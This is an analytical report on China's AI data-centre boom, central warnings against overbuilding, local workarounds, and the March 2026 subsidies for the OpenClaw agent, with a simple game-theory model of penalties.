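Chip quality is a large part of the problem. Foreign export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and domestic factories cannot make enough good ones. 赛格大道 estimates that the most advanced production lines of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can supply about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for at least 4.2 million Chinese ones. A city data centre filled with weaker chips in 2023 does little to close that gap.

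Software makes the available computing capacity harder to use. Developers write AI programs for a particular family of chips, and moving a model to another maker's chips can mean rewriting large parts of the code. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) describes the cost as enormous. Reuters found that many local centres have a mixture of Nvidia, Huawei and other chips. Combining these into a single service is difficult. So a company may reasonably turn down cheap compute if its engineers would need months to adapt to it.

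Cluster size matters most for training. CAICT estimates that training a general-purpose model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes a cluster of at least 10,000 powerful chips. Centres with a few hundred P are enough to run models, or to adapt smaller ones to a particular industry. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100 chips for 54 days. A centre with 1,000 of the same chips would need about 864 days, even without any slowdowns, and the model would be out of date long before it was finished.

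Sixteen such centres in sixteen cities could in theory share the work, but their chips would have to exchange data constantly over long distances. Two trials suggest this may become easier. China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart and kept more than 95% of the computing power that a single cluster would have provided. China Mobile and its partners kept more than 98% in a test with a 70-billion-parameter model. But these telecoms companies have excellent connections, and linking a dozen county centres with different chips would be harder.

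Distance can also be a problem for running models, though probably a smaller one than critics suggest. The central government wanted delays between western data centres and their eastern customers to be no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that many western sites had missed this target, while CAICT says that connections between the hubs have largely met it. Both could be true, since many data centres are outside the hubs. But not every service needs such speed. CAICT puts the acceptable delay at about 50 milliseconds for a text chatbot, 100 for talking to a robot and 200 for generating images or video. Computing takes up part of that time, but a data centre that misses the 20-millisecond target may still suit many of these jobs.

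Other projects would struggle anywhere because nobody looked for customers first. 盛 says some centres forecast income from demand they had no signed contracts for. Others spent heavily on chips and neglected the data, software and technical help that a hospital or factory needs to use them.

The central government has responded by trying to connect the scattered machines so that customers anywhere can rent them. Under its 2025 action plan, MIIT aims to have standardised links between most public computing resources by 2028. Some cities have already started. A platform in Wuxi, near Shanghai, connects 20 computing centres with 3,555 P, and by late 2025 it had served 17 companies in deals worth about 24 million yuan. These links can help customers find spare chips, but they don't improve the performance of old ones.

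### The dispute over overbuilding

The Strategist argues that China has built too many data centres. Local governments competed for them with subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks, and put them in places without enough fibre-optic cable, skilled staff or customers. Some centres in western China were only 20% to 30% used, while national policy aimed for more than 60%. The Strategist concludes that many centres may become stranded assets, meaning investments that lose their value before they pay for themselves.

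The evidence on location and local competition is convincing, but the argument about electricity discounts is weaker. The Strategist treats the discounts for data centres with Chinese chips as a sign that demand is low, but an operator could want cheaper power even if its data centre were full.

In *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, a commentary for the research centre Carnegie China, Ma (2026) instead sees "relative underinvestment". He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the biggest American cloud companies spend about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the four largest Chinese ones, and his own estimate is similar. He suggests that Chinese companies may spend less because they can rely on state-backed data centres.

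The available figures offer little support for that explanation. Reuters found 24.7 billion yuan of state procurement in 2024. 赛格大道 expects Tencent to invest about 180 billion yuan in 2026, Alibaba more than 200 billion and ByteDance at least 300 billion. These figures cover different years, and the Reuters figure may leave out much of what state telecoms companies spend. Even so, state-backed centres would have to be many times larger than the procurement records suggest to make up for a gap of eight to one.

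Ma also points out that China's new energy plan treats computing as a way to use up surplus wind and solar power, which grid operators in the west often have to turn away. If this works, western data centres have a value that utilisation figures don't measure. But idle chips draw much less electricity than busy ones, so the centres would need customers to absorb much of the surplus.

Both sides can be right, because The Strategist compares capacity with the customers found for it, while Ma compares Chinese spending with American spending. A county can have 1,000 old chips that nobody wants while a developer in Hangzhou waits for 10,000 new ones. Preventing the next county from buying more old chips would not delay the developer, and might help if the money or electricity went to a better site. A limit on large clusters in Ulanqab, however, could delay the developer.

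It is harder to judge how much of today's idle capacity will stay idle. National capacity grew to 2.77 times its previous size in the year to June 2026. Even if use had doubled in that time, utilisation would have fallen from, say, 40% to 29%. New centres also take time to install machines and sign up customers. A low utilisation rate in a centre's first year may therefore mean little, but after three years it would mean that the chips had lost most of their value without being used much.

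Better data may settle some of this. According to IT之家, Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said in July 2026 that a single database now covers 70% of the country's computing resources and shows in real time how each centre is running. The National Data Administration has access to it. Its figures, broken down by chip type and centre age, would be much more useful than a national average of 30%.

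## What central warnings tell local governments to do

The central government warned local governments against overbuilding before most of today's computing centres existed. Its 2021 plan for national computing hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, called for orderly development and told officials to avoid *yihong ershang*, or everyone rushing in at once. The building boom began the following year. Central officials and state newspapers have kept repeating the phrase while also asking local governments for more AI and computing power.

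A mayor who hears a warning like this has to work out whether it obliges him to do anything. That depends partly on its form:

- A remark is something that a leader says in a speech or at a press briefing, or that a state newspaper prints. Nobody can break it, though ignoring one from Xi may be bad for a career.
- A guideline is a document sent to governments that sets a direction and leaves them to decide what follows from it.
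- An approval threshold is a condition that a project must meet before officials may approve it.
- A ban rules out a type of project whatever its merits.

Suppose a county wants to build a 500 P computing centre but has no customers yet. If Beijing only remarks that local governments shouldn't rush in, the county can carry on. If Beijing issues a guideline against duplication, the county can argue that its centre is different from the one next door. A rule requiring a signed contract would stop the project until the county found a buyer, and a ban on small centres would stop it even if it had one.

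### Instructions that forbid, endorse or leave room

Political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang sorts central directives by what they allow. Red directives forbid something, black ones endorse it, and grey ones are vague or invite local governments to experiment. Ang used a computer program to sort 4,923 directives that the State Council and the Party's Central Office issued between 1978 and 2017. The program counted words that indicate each color, such as "explore" and "gradually" for grey. Of the directives, 23% were grey, 20% black and 14% red. The rest were routine notices.

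Excluding routine notices, 59% of the directives on new industries, including e-commerce, big data and AI, were grey, the highest share of any field. Only 9% were red, and those dated from the early 2000s and mostly dealt with politically sensitive material on the internet. Ang argues that leaders leave room where they don't yet know what will work, and draw clear lines in fields such as public security, banking and land.

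The share of grey directives peaked in 2015, under Xi, which Ang's *How Beijing Commands* presents as somewhat surprising given his reputation for tightening central control. Its data end in 2017, however, and the centre may have become blunter since.

Red directives can be very precise. In 2011 the State Council capped the country's annual water use at 670 billion cubic metres. Officials then divided the cap into quotas for regions and industries, and superiors evaluated local leaders partly on compliance.

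A warning's colour doesn't depend on its form. A minister can forbid something in a speech that has no legal force, and a formal directive can be too vague to change anything. Ang's scheme covers only formal directives, so applying it to speeches and newspaper articles goes slightly beyond its scope.

### Thresholds for new data centres

The central government's 2024 action plan for greener data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, sets a threshold for new construction. If a city's data centres have been running for at least a year and less than half of their racks hold equipment, the city should "in principle" plan no new clusters and no large or very large data centres.

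Outsiders can check whether cities follow this rule, which they can't do for most of the later warnings. But the words "in principle" allow exceptions, and a city that fails the test can still build small data centres. The rule also measures how many racks are occupied, not how much the chips in them are used. Average occupancy nationally is well above 50%, so many cities with idle chips would presumably pass.

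In 2025 the NDRC went further, though mostly out of public view. On 16 April the financial news service Cailianshe reported that the NDRC had begun a nationwide review of AI data centres, according to Trivium China's *NDRC probes AI data center boom amid inefficiency concerns* (2025). By then local governments had backed more than 200 of these centres, most of them small.

The review included a national count of computing facilities. For this count, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told local companies to report every facility they had built, were building or planned to build, as of midnight on 31 March 2025. Companies had to give the investment, rack occupancy, number of chips and share of chips made in China, and the commission threatened to trace bad data back to whoever had supplied it. The central government apparently still had no reliable inventory of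 its own three years into the boom.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that the NDRC had tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and had barred local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the matter said that new projects also needed a contract to sell their compute and had to meet a minimum utilization rate, which the person did not specify.

The NDRC does not appear to have published these rules and did not answer Reuters' questions about them, so it is unclear what counts as "small" or how much of a centre's capacity the contract must cover. A 30% minimum would allow many projects that a 70% minimum would block. Local officials may well have a fuller text, since unpublished documents can bind them, but nobody outside the government can tell whether a given project broke the rules.

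Officials also may not apply the contract rule everywhere. In November 2026 the state newspaper *Economic Daily* recommended that new computing centres line up uses and purchase agreements before approval, as if this were not already required. The rule may cover only some projects, or the newspaper may have been asking for better enforcement.

### Xi's question and the NDRC's answer

At a meeting on urban development in Beijing in July 2025, Xi complained that new projects were "always the same few things", namely AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, as translated in Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). *People's Daily* put the question on its front page.

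Xi plainly meant the answer to his question to be no. But he didn't say which provinces should stop, and every governor can believe that his own should continue. Xi objected to provinces all choosing the same industries, and a province could meet that objection by specialising in one part of AI.

Six weeks later the NDRC gave much the same answer. Zhang Kailin, deputy head of its innovation and high-tech department, promised at a briefing on the AI Plus plan to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" and asked provinces to build on their own strengths. The State Council had issued the plan that week, with targets for the spread of smart devices and AI agents. Nurmamat's *China doubles down on AI* reports that the NDRC also said it would continue to support compute vouchers and try out subsidies for consumers who buy AI products.

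A Bloomberg report carried by Fortune noted that the NDRC had not said which part of the AI industry needed moderation. The report interpreted the aim as a more measured approach that would not slow overall progress. That seems right, given what else the NDRC promised the same day. The full briefing gave city officials several specific reasons to do more and only a vague reason to be careful.

### More compute in 2026

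In 2026 the centre began asking for much more computing power. The government's annual work report in March called for very large computing clusters. In April the Politburo listed a national computing network among six kinds of infrastructure to build up, alongside water, power, telecoms, underground pipes and logistics. Zhu Keli, who runs a Chinese economic research institute, told *Economic Daily* that he roughly estimated investment in the six networks and related fields would exceed 7 trillion yuan that year. He gave no separate figure for computing.

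The central government is also preparing its own data-centre plan. It would cost about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). The NDRC would lead the work, and China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the network, which would link the country's scattered facilities into one system by 2028. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips.

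Spread evenly over five years, 2 trillion yuan is 400 billion a year, about 16 times the state procurement that Reuters found for 2024. The plan is a draft, and the final sum may differ. But leaders who thought China had too much AI compute would be very unlikely to consider such a plan.

On 18 June, about a week after that report, journalists asked the NDRC about the large-scale investment in the computing network. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said that market forces would play the decisive role and that the NDRC would help with coordination and policy guidance, according to *Securities Times*. She said that national capacity was already 2.5 times what it had been a year earlier and that she expected rapid growth to continue.

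A market-led network is hard to reconcile with one that the NDRC plans and two state companies run. Li may have meant that operators should build where they expect paying customers, and that the government will not guarantee a return. Whatever she meant, she did not announce a limit on total capacity. If the market decides how much to build, capacity can grow as fast as demand and chip supply allow.

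State newspapers gave equally mixed advice. In late May Wu Hao wrote in *Economic Daily* that regions must not "develop blindly" for the sake of scale and should fit projects to local demand. Yet he also urged poorer inland regions to seize a rare opportunity, and described without criticism how Ningxia, a small north-western region, plans to quadruple its AI compute by 2030. In July Meng Fanzhe warned in *People's Daily* against rushing in, but also defended building ahead of demand. He wrote that "today's moderate redundancy" often leaves room for growth tomorrow, an argument officials could use to justify half-empty computing centres.

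### Penalties for losses, and a visit to Ulanqab

A more binding text followed on 9 October, when the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued opinions on developing "new quality productive forces", the official term for industries driven by advanced technology. Ren Zhongbao, another deputy head in the NDRC's innovation department, highlighted two provisions at a briefing on 20 October, China National Radio reported. Officials are to face serious consequences for major losses caused by rushing in or blind investment, and they may not misuse policies in the name of the new industries.

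These provisions threaten officials personally, which the earlier remarks did not. But the first applies only after the money is lost, and the sentence that Ren quoted does not define a major loss. A mayor may still approve a doubtful computing centre if he expects it to succeed, or expects to move to another post before it fails. How much the provision deters him will depend on whether investigators pursue officials who have already moved.

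The same document orders the full rollout of AI Plus, an efficient supply of compute, algorithms and data, and a national computing network. The centre's strongest recent warning on AI therefore consists of two prohibitions in a document that mostly promotes the technology.

A week later Xi visited a development zone in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with a large data-centre industry. He asked officials to run existing projects efficiently and finish the later ones on schedule, according to CCTV News. He also told people there that the computing industry's growth was accelerating and that it had broad prospects, *Inner Mongolia Daily* reported. By then Ulanqab had signed 109 computing projects and had 172,000 petaflops of computing capacity in operation.

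Guo Xiaoling, who heads the city's big data bureau, told the newspaper that Xi had asked whether any national policy supported the industry in 2013, when Ulanqab entered it. She took the question as a sign that he approved of the city's early start. He may have approved, but an official in another city could easily conclude from her account that the centre rewards those who build first and get permission later.

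### The *Study Times* article

Nearly six weeks after the visit, *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Party school that trains senior officials, published a very different passage from the same trip in *算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* (2026). The article quoted Xi as saying that his biggest worry about the new industries was still "disorderly development". If everyone rushed in and then scattered, he said, the effect on people's enthusiasm would be even worse. He also criticised places that compete blindly without regard for their own conditions.

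This is one of the clearest statements of the warnings' purpose. Xi was worried about a bust partly because it would discourage people from developing these industries.

The article, published on 25 November, criticises idle computing capacity, projects launched without thought and duplicate construction. It says companies owned by local governments bought low-end and mid-range chips that are not powerful enough for large models. If a finished centre never attracts customers, its costs can leave local state companies short of cash and in debt for years, and may threaten the financial system.

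*Study Times* calls for officials to tighten the approval and registration of computing projects and to "strictly control" inefficient ones outside the national hubs. It also calls for the orderly deployment of large clusters and predicts that the industry will keep growing. If adopted, these proposals would make it harder for a county outside the hubs to build a small centre, but they might have little effect on the companies with the biggest clusters. An article in a Party newspaper has no legal force, though it may show which way policy is moving.

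Some outlying projects might deserve an exception. According to the article, car networks, medical diagnosis and financial trading need computing close to their users. A rule that treated every site outside a hub as suspect could slow some useful applications of AI.

In an editorial the next day, Yicai blamed local incentives and argued that AI is at an early stage, when nobody knows which kind of compute will be profitable. It said this stage is better suited to many separate companies trying different things at their own risk than to the large building programmes of a mature industry. The criticism is aimed at local governments, but it also applies to a 2 trillion yuan national plan.

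### Do the warnings aim to slow AI?

| Warning | What it objects to | Form | Ang's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action plan, 2024 | Large new data centres in cities where over half the racks are empty | Approval threshold | Red, softened by "in principle" |
| NDRC rules, 2025 | Small local government projects; centres without buyers | Ban and threshold, unpublished | Red |
| Xi, July 2025 | Every province choosing the same industries | Remark | Grey |
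| NDRC, August 2025 | "Disorderly competition" | Remark | Grey, with black for AI Plus |
| *Economic Daily*, May 2026 | Blind pursuit of scale | Newspaper article | Grey |
| Central Committee and State Council, October 2026 | Blind investment that causes major losses | Formal directive | Red on losses, black on AI |
| *Study Times*, November 2026 | Idle and duplicated centres; local debt | Newspaper article | Grey, proposing red limits outside the hubs |

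These warnings appear to be aimed at waste rather than at slowing AI down. None of them is directed against the speed of progress, the country's total compute, big clusters that are fully used, or models that are becoming too capable, as some should be if Beijing were starting to slow AI down. Nor does any of them set a national ceiling and divide it into quotas, as the State Council did for water.

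The October opinions call for systems to monitor AI, give early warning of danger and respond to emergencies, so that the technology stays "safe, reliable and controllable". But this comes in the same paragraph that orders the full rollout of AI Plus. The provision against blind investment is about losses, and the document doesn't present lower investment as a way to make AI safer.

The central government seems to want more AI from fewer, better-chosen projects. Public texts are imperfect evidence of what leaders want, and a government that privately wished to slow AI might prefer to talk about waste. But that wish would not easily explain why Beijing was telling Ulanqab to finish its data centres on time and drafting a huge building plan of its own.

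The warnings target duplication and debt, but several of them would also move decisions upwards. Ren said that the NDRC would make provincial planners keep tighter control of city and county plans, *Study Times* calls for large clusters and strict limits outside the hubs, and the draft national plan would put two centrally owned telecoms companies in charge of most of the network. These measures could reduce waste and would leave local governments with less say over AI.

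### Who gets the blame

Patricia Thornton, a political scientist at Oxford, thinks this shift of power is a large part of the aim. In *Punching Down* (2025), she traces the word "involution" from internet slang to official policy. From about 2018, office workers and students used it to complain about competing ever harder for very little. In July 2024, the Politburo applied it to companies and asked industries to regulate themselves. By December, the leadership was promising to correct the behaviour of "local governments and enterprises".

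According to her, the centre took up a popular complaint and turned it against its own subordinates. This makes the leadership look responsive and lets it direct anger about price wars and insecure jobs away from itself. It also supports an older project, the "unified national market", which would remove local barriers to trade and give the centre more control over who may enter a market.

Thornton's best evidence is that the central government encourages the competition it condemns. She cites the research company Rhodium Group, which found that the central government paid for 90% of subsidies to car buyers in late 2024, even as it blamed local governments and companies for price wars. The central government also sets the targets that local officials compete to meet. She therefore expects occasional crackdowns but little change in local officials' incentives.

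The evidence that the centre means to shift blame is weaker. Thornton cites 2023 surveys in which the official slogan of a "new normal" of slower growth led people to hold local officials more responsible for economic problems. This shows that official language can shift blame downwards, but the surveys did not test the word "involution". Xi was already complaining about local protectionism in 2013, long before the word became popular, so he may believe what he says about local governments.

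Her examples come mostly from cars and solar panels, but her argument fits AI fairly well. *Study Times* criticises local governments for grabbing an "entry ticket" to the computing industry, and mentions only in passing that the rules for sharing taxes and counting GDP between regions need work. Local governments can't change those rules by themselves, but they do deserve some of the blame. *Economic Daily* reported in November that the idle capacity was mainly in traditional data centres, small computing centres and platforms owned by local governments, while the three state telecoms companies were profitable overall.

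Thornton wants the state to apply its fair-competition rules to national champions and state-owned companies as well as to local firms. In computing, that would mean questioning China Mobile about an empty data centre as closely as it would question a county.

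## How local governments respond to central limits

The NDRC's 2025 rules barred local governments from small computing projects and required new centres to have a buyer for their compute. A county that had planned a small centre with no buyer could drop the project, get a friendly private company to build it on the same plot, or build it anyway and leave it out of its reports.

If the county drops the plan, it complies with the rule, and the rule achieves its purpose. If it brings in the private company, that is formal compliance, which means meeting a rule while defeating its purpose. If it builds anyway, openly or in secret, that is defiance. Some cryptocurrency miners secretly defied China's 2021 ban on mining.

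It is hard to tell real compliance from merely formal compliance without knowing a rule's purpose. A centre built at a private company's risk serves the NDRC's purpose quite well if the aim was to protect public money, but defeats it if the aim was to have fewer idle chips. A person familiar with the rules told Reuters that the aim was to prevent waste of resources, which could mean either.

The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization complied when the NDRC and two other central agencies ordered the 2025 survey of computing facilities. It passed the order on and told companies that they could not normally change their figures after submitting them. But filling in a survey is much easier for a city than giving up a project. Some local governments have defied clear prohibitions by taking on new hidden debts or offering unauthorised tax breaks, as the Ministry of Finance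 complained in March 2026. Most of the evidence on computing centres does not show compliance or defiance so clearly.

### Ways around the limits on computing centres

*Liaowang*'s May 2026 investigation covered computing centres as well as vouchers. It found that some places, eager to attract companies, had devised ways around Beijing's limits on centres built by governments and state firms.

In some of these places, private companies take the lead. They supply computing power through a mix of building and leasing, and they take on part of the local government's work of attracting investment. A company with chips to rent out has a reason to bring AI firms to the area because they are potential customers.

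Yuzhong, a central district of Chongqing, encourages something similar through a published policy. In June 2025, about three months after the cut-off date for the NDRC's new rules, the district government offered companies a one-off payment of up to 2 million yuan for investing in computing infrastructure there. Officials set the amount according to the size of the investment, the jobs and revenue it brings, its capacity and the number of firms it serves. Nothing in the policy suggests an attempt to evade the rules, and 2 million yuan is little compared with the cost of a large centre. But such a payment lets a district promote construction without building anything itself.

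Elsewhere, state firms buy servers without building a computing centre and rent them to small and medium-sized local companies. A manager at a state firm in eastern China told *Liaowang* that this gets around "window guidance", the informal, unpublished instructions that regulators give. The manager said it also puts less strain on the firm's cash, lets the firm keep ownership of the AI chips and helps the government attract investment.

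Buying servers can work as a loophole because some of the limits apply only to buildings. The 2024 action plan for data centres, for example, requires a city to have equipment in half its racks before it plans a large new data centre, but this rule does not mention servers that a firm puts into an existing building. Such purchases can even help a city meet the threshold. Suppose a city has equipment in 4,500 of its 10,000 racks, or 45%. If a state firm fills another 600, occupancy rises to 51%, and the city may plan a large new data centre even if nobody has rented the new servers.

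A firm can have good reasons to own servers without having a local data centre. For example, a Shenzhen company built an AI cluster under Longgang district's AI plan but housed the machines in a data centre in Guizhou, according to a maintenance tender on the district government's website. Guizhou is one of the national hubs where Beijing wants such machines to go. Another Longgang tender is for AI servers and network switches, partly to meet the needs of "potential" customers. The 2025 rules reportedly require a signed contract, not just potential customers, but they may not apply to a purchase of servers.

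The workarounds also differ in who bears the loss if customers don't come. A private company that owns the servers loses its own money, unless the local government has promised it rent or subsidies. If a state firm buys them, the public still bears the loss, but it appears in the firm's accounts instead of the government's budget.

The state firm also avoids less of the loss than the manager's description suggests, because most of the loss comes from the chips. In the earlier example of a city that spent equal sums on a building and on chips, the chips made up 333 million of the 358 million yuan lost in a year without customers. If the city had bought only the chips and put them in an existing building, it would have spent half as much but still lost 93% as much.

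*Liaowang*'s report establishes that these workarounds exist, but not how common they are. It does not count the places that use them, and the people who described them were anonymous. It also mentions a place that built a large computing centre although local demand would fill less than a third of it. The centre might still find customers elsewhere.

A local government can also obey a limit on building while spending more on something the centre allows. Under its original AI measures, Longgang district paid up to 30% of a firm's compute bill, capped at 6 million yuan. The revised measures, linked to city and district plans that begin in 2025, raise those limits to 50% and 20 million yuan. The NDRC has supported compute vouchers, so the increase breaks no rule, but it adds to the subsidy race that *Liaowang* criticised.

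### Why more than 100 projects were cancelled

Reuters found 11 cancelled data-centre projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to mid-2025, about six times as many per month.

The 2025 rules can explain only part of this, because they applied to projects planned after 20 March 2025, about four months before the 18-month period ended. The 2024 threshold may have stopped some large projects, but Reuters attributed the cancellations to local governments' growing concern about returns. That concern was reasonable, given that utilisation was an estimated 20% to 30%.

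There were also many more projects to cancel. State procurement for these centres came to about 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 and 37.1 billion from the start of 2024 to late July 2025. That is 4.6 cancellations per billion yuan in 2023 and about 2.7 in the later period. This is a crude measure, since the average project may have grown and "more than 100" is a minimum. Still, cancellations may not have become more common relative to the amount of building.

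The published totals don't show whether central rules or poor returns were the main cause of the cancellations. A breakdown by month and type of project would help. If central rules were the main cause, cancellations should have jumped after March 2025, particularly among small government projects, including some with good prospects. If poor returns were the main cause, weak projects should have stopped throughout the period, whoever owned them.

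Building continued afterwards. The 12.4 billion yuan that Reuters found for 2025 up to late July implies an annual rate of about 22 billion, a little below the 2024 figure. National AI computing capacity then nearly tripled in the year to June 2026. Technology and telecoms companies probably account for much of that growth, so local governments may have held back even as the total rose. Some of the cancelled projects may also have returned as private centres or server purchases, in which case the number of cancellations overstates local governments' restraint.

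### The OpenClaw subsidies of March 2026

OpenClaw, a free AI agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, can control a user's computer and carry out tasks such as booking flights and sorting email. Its logo is a red lobster, so Chinese users call running one "raising lobsters". On 6 March 2026, hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for help installing it, according to EyeShenzhen (2026). The agent needs wide access to a user's files and accounts, so a badly configured copy is dangerous.

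Local governments hoped it would produce "one-person companies", in which a founder uses AI agents instead of staff. Longgang published a draft support policy the day after the Tencent queue, and other places followed within days.

| Date in March 2026 | Local governments | Central bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Longgang publishes 10 draft measures | |
| 8 | | MIIT warns of risky OpenClaw settings |
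| 9 | Wuxi's high-tech zone publishes 12 draft measures | |
| 10 | Hefei's high-tech zone proposes 15 measures; Longhua district in Shenzhen proposes 10 | |
| 11 | | The National Vulnerability Database issues guidance on reducing the risks |
| 14 | Longgang holds an OpenClaw conference | |

*China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng 2026), an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, counts six places that issued such drafts within a week: Longgang, the Wuxi and Hefei zones, the small city of Changshu in Jiangsu province, and districts of Hangzhou and Nanjing. It leaves out Longhua. Beijing municipality and Shanghai offered no subsidies specifically for OpenClaw in this period.

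Longgang District government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* (2026) would have covered up to 40% of a firm's spending on OpenClaw-type agents, capped at 2 million yuan a year. It also proposed 30% off "lobster boxes" (storage devices sold ready to run the agent), three months of free compute for new one-person companies, and up to 10 million yuan of equity investment. Wuxi focused on manufacturing, offering up to 5 million yuan for advances in areas such as robots and automated inspection, according to Zhang's *China's Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity*. Hefei's zone offered projects up to 10 million yuan, according to Jiemian News' *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom*. Longhua proposed up to 20 million yuan for key projects, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026).

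Cheng argues that districts were shifting from competing for companies and staff to competing over how many agents ran locally and how much compute they used. The discounts on agents and compute support this, but local governments still used the older methods too. Longgang proposed up to 100,000 yuan for graduates who settled there, and Changshu offered qualified people up to 2 million yuan in housing support.

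An official in an eastern province thought many of these moves simply followed the trend, according to Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*. Her province had little basis for an AI industry, yet her city had set up an AI task force with nine working groups and was preparing its own OpenClaw policies. Officials had to keep talking about AI, she said, or "you may appear to lag behind". Her government had pushed DeepSeek's model just as hard a year earlier but had since mostly switched to ByteDance's.

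### How the drafts dealt with security

Longgang published its draft the day before MIIT's alert, so the draft was not a response to it. The draft requires personal details to be removed from public data before developers get it, but none of its ten measures sets security conditions for the agent itself. It also lists government services among the areas where the district would reward OpenClaw projects.

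Wuxi's draft came out a day after the alert and was more careful. Baptista reported in *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings* (Reuters, 9 March) that cloud platforms offering OpenClaw would have to block its access to folders of sensitive data. The zone would also look into setting up a centre to advise firms on matters such as sending data abroad. The draft's rewards included 500,000 yuan for specialised industrial models that had obtained national approval (Wuxi government, 2026). Officials may have added these conditions because of the alert, but they could hardly have written the whole policy overnight.

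The security clauses address only some of the risks. Blocking sensitive folders protects the data in them, but an agent can still delete other files or misuse an account. Chinese companies soon released their own versions of OpenClaw that ran on Chinese models and kept data on domestic servers or the user's machine. Nikkei Asia expected this to ease many of Beijing's worries about data, though a badly configured agent could still make mistakes.

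### Defiance or tolerated experiment?

The central warnings did not forbid local governments from subsidising OpenClaw. MIIT's alert was about default and improper settings that could expose users to attacks, and the National Vulnerability Database, which is attached to the ministry, explained how to reduce the risks. The warnings clearly did not deter Longgang, but it did not have to break a rule to go ahead. At its conference on 14 March, engineers from the AI company Moonshot installed the software for visitors free of charge.

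Authorities were stricter with government agencies and state-owned companies, reportedly warning them against installing OpenClaw on work devices, according to China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom*. Futian, another Shenzhen district, came closest to ignoring this warning. Over the weekend of 7 and 8 March, it launched an "AI Digital Employee" for its own departments that included OpenClaw, according to China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026).

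Even this may not have been defiance, because Futian may have acted before the warning reached it, and a system on a government network is different from a copy that an official installs on an office laptop. According to Shenzhen Government Online, a representative of the supplier said the system used the network's existing cloud security. The supplier had an interest in saying so, since it hoped to sell similar systems to other governments.

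State-backed infrastructure also encouraged the OpenClaw craze. The National Supercomputing Internet Platform, which rents out compute from centres around the country, gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens for two weeks and discounted use after that. The episode is better described as tacit permission from Beijing than as local defiance. China Policy concluded that the central government had no unified policy and seemed to be tacitly allowing local experiments while it worried about cybersecurity.

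The centre does not seem to have settled the matter later in the year either. A backlash from people calling themselves "lobster victims" prompted regulators to act, according to The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (2026). But in a July speech, Xi called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the leadership knows development and security can conflict but insists on having both, and has yet to decide how to balance them. Webster was writing about models that anyone can download, but local officials had the same problem with OpenClaw, because they could cite central policy both for promoting it and for being careful with it.

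It is unclear whether Longgang, Wuxi or Hefei adopted their drafts. Later measures elsewhere emphasized one-person companies. On 13 May, Shanghai's Yangpu district issued final measures, *关于支持打造 OPC 超级个体社区的若干措施* (2026), for founders who use AI as a "virtual team". In July, Jiangsu, the province that includes Wuxi and Changshu, issued measures for one-person AI companies and agents in general, according to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu Issues Measures to Support AI OPC Innovation and Development* (2026). An April draft for Beijing municipality's administrative sub-centre, *关于北京城市副中心支持数智创新OPC创新发展的若干措施*, offers each one-person company up to 300,000 yuan a year in model vouchers and 500,000 in compute vouchers.

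Local governments generally kept the subsidies but relied less on OpenClaw's name. The security warnings may have encouraged this, or the product may just have gone out of fashion. Qianhai, a development zone in Shenzhen, still included help with running OpenClaw in *前海OPC社区配套支持措施*, along with up to 50 P of free shared compute a year.

Longgang had intended its measures to last three years, but by early April the people who had charged to install OpenClaw were charging to remove it, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2026). By September the United States had more copies running than China, and a Chinese technology outlet called the software a "relic of the past". Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, attributed the decline mainly to the difficulty of using the software and the cost of tokens. As with the cancelled data centres, disappointing results seem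 to have reduced enthusiasm more than central warnings did.

### How large a penalty would have to be

The centre never banned the OpenClaw subsidies, so the episode does not show how districts would react to a ban with penalties. The two-city game gives some idea of what such a ban would need. In it, an AI company is worth 10 to either city, a subsidy costs 3, and each city gains 2 by subsidising, whatever the other does.

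Suppose the centre bans the subsidy. If a city breaks the ban, the centre catches it with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*. The expected penalty for breaking the ban is *p* × *F*, and the ban stops both cities if this is more than 2. The table shows what happens with a penalty of 4.

| A city's average result | The other city offers nothing | The other city subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| It offers nothing | 5 | 0 |
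| It subsidises, no ban | 7 | 2 |
| It subsidises, the centre always detects it | 3 | −2 |
| It subsidises, the centre detects it one time in four | 6 | 1 |

If detection is certain, each city does better by offering nothing, so both stop subsidising and get 5 each. The ban leaves them better off than they were without it. If workarounds cut the chance of detection to one in four, the expected penalty is only 1. Both cities then subsidise again and end up with 1 each, which is worse than having no ban.

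The centre could make the ban effective again by raising the penalty above 8 or by catching more than half of the cases. It could also make workarounds more expensive. A private partner wants a profit, for example, and a state firm has to pay for space in someone else's data centre. If the centre catches one case in four, a city still gains from a workaround that costs it 0.5, but not from one that costs more than 1.

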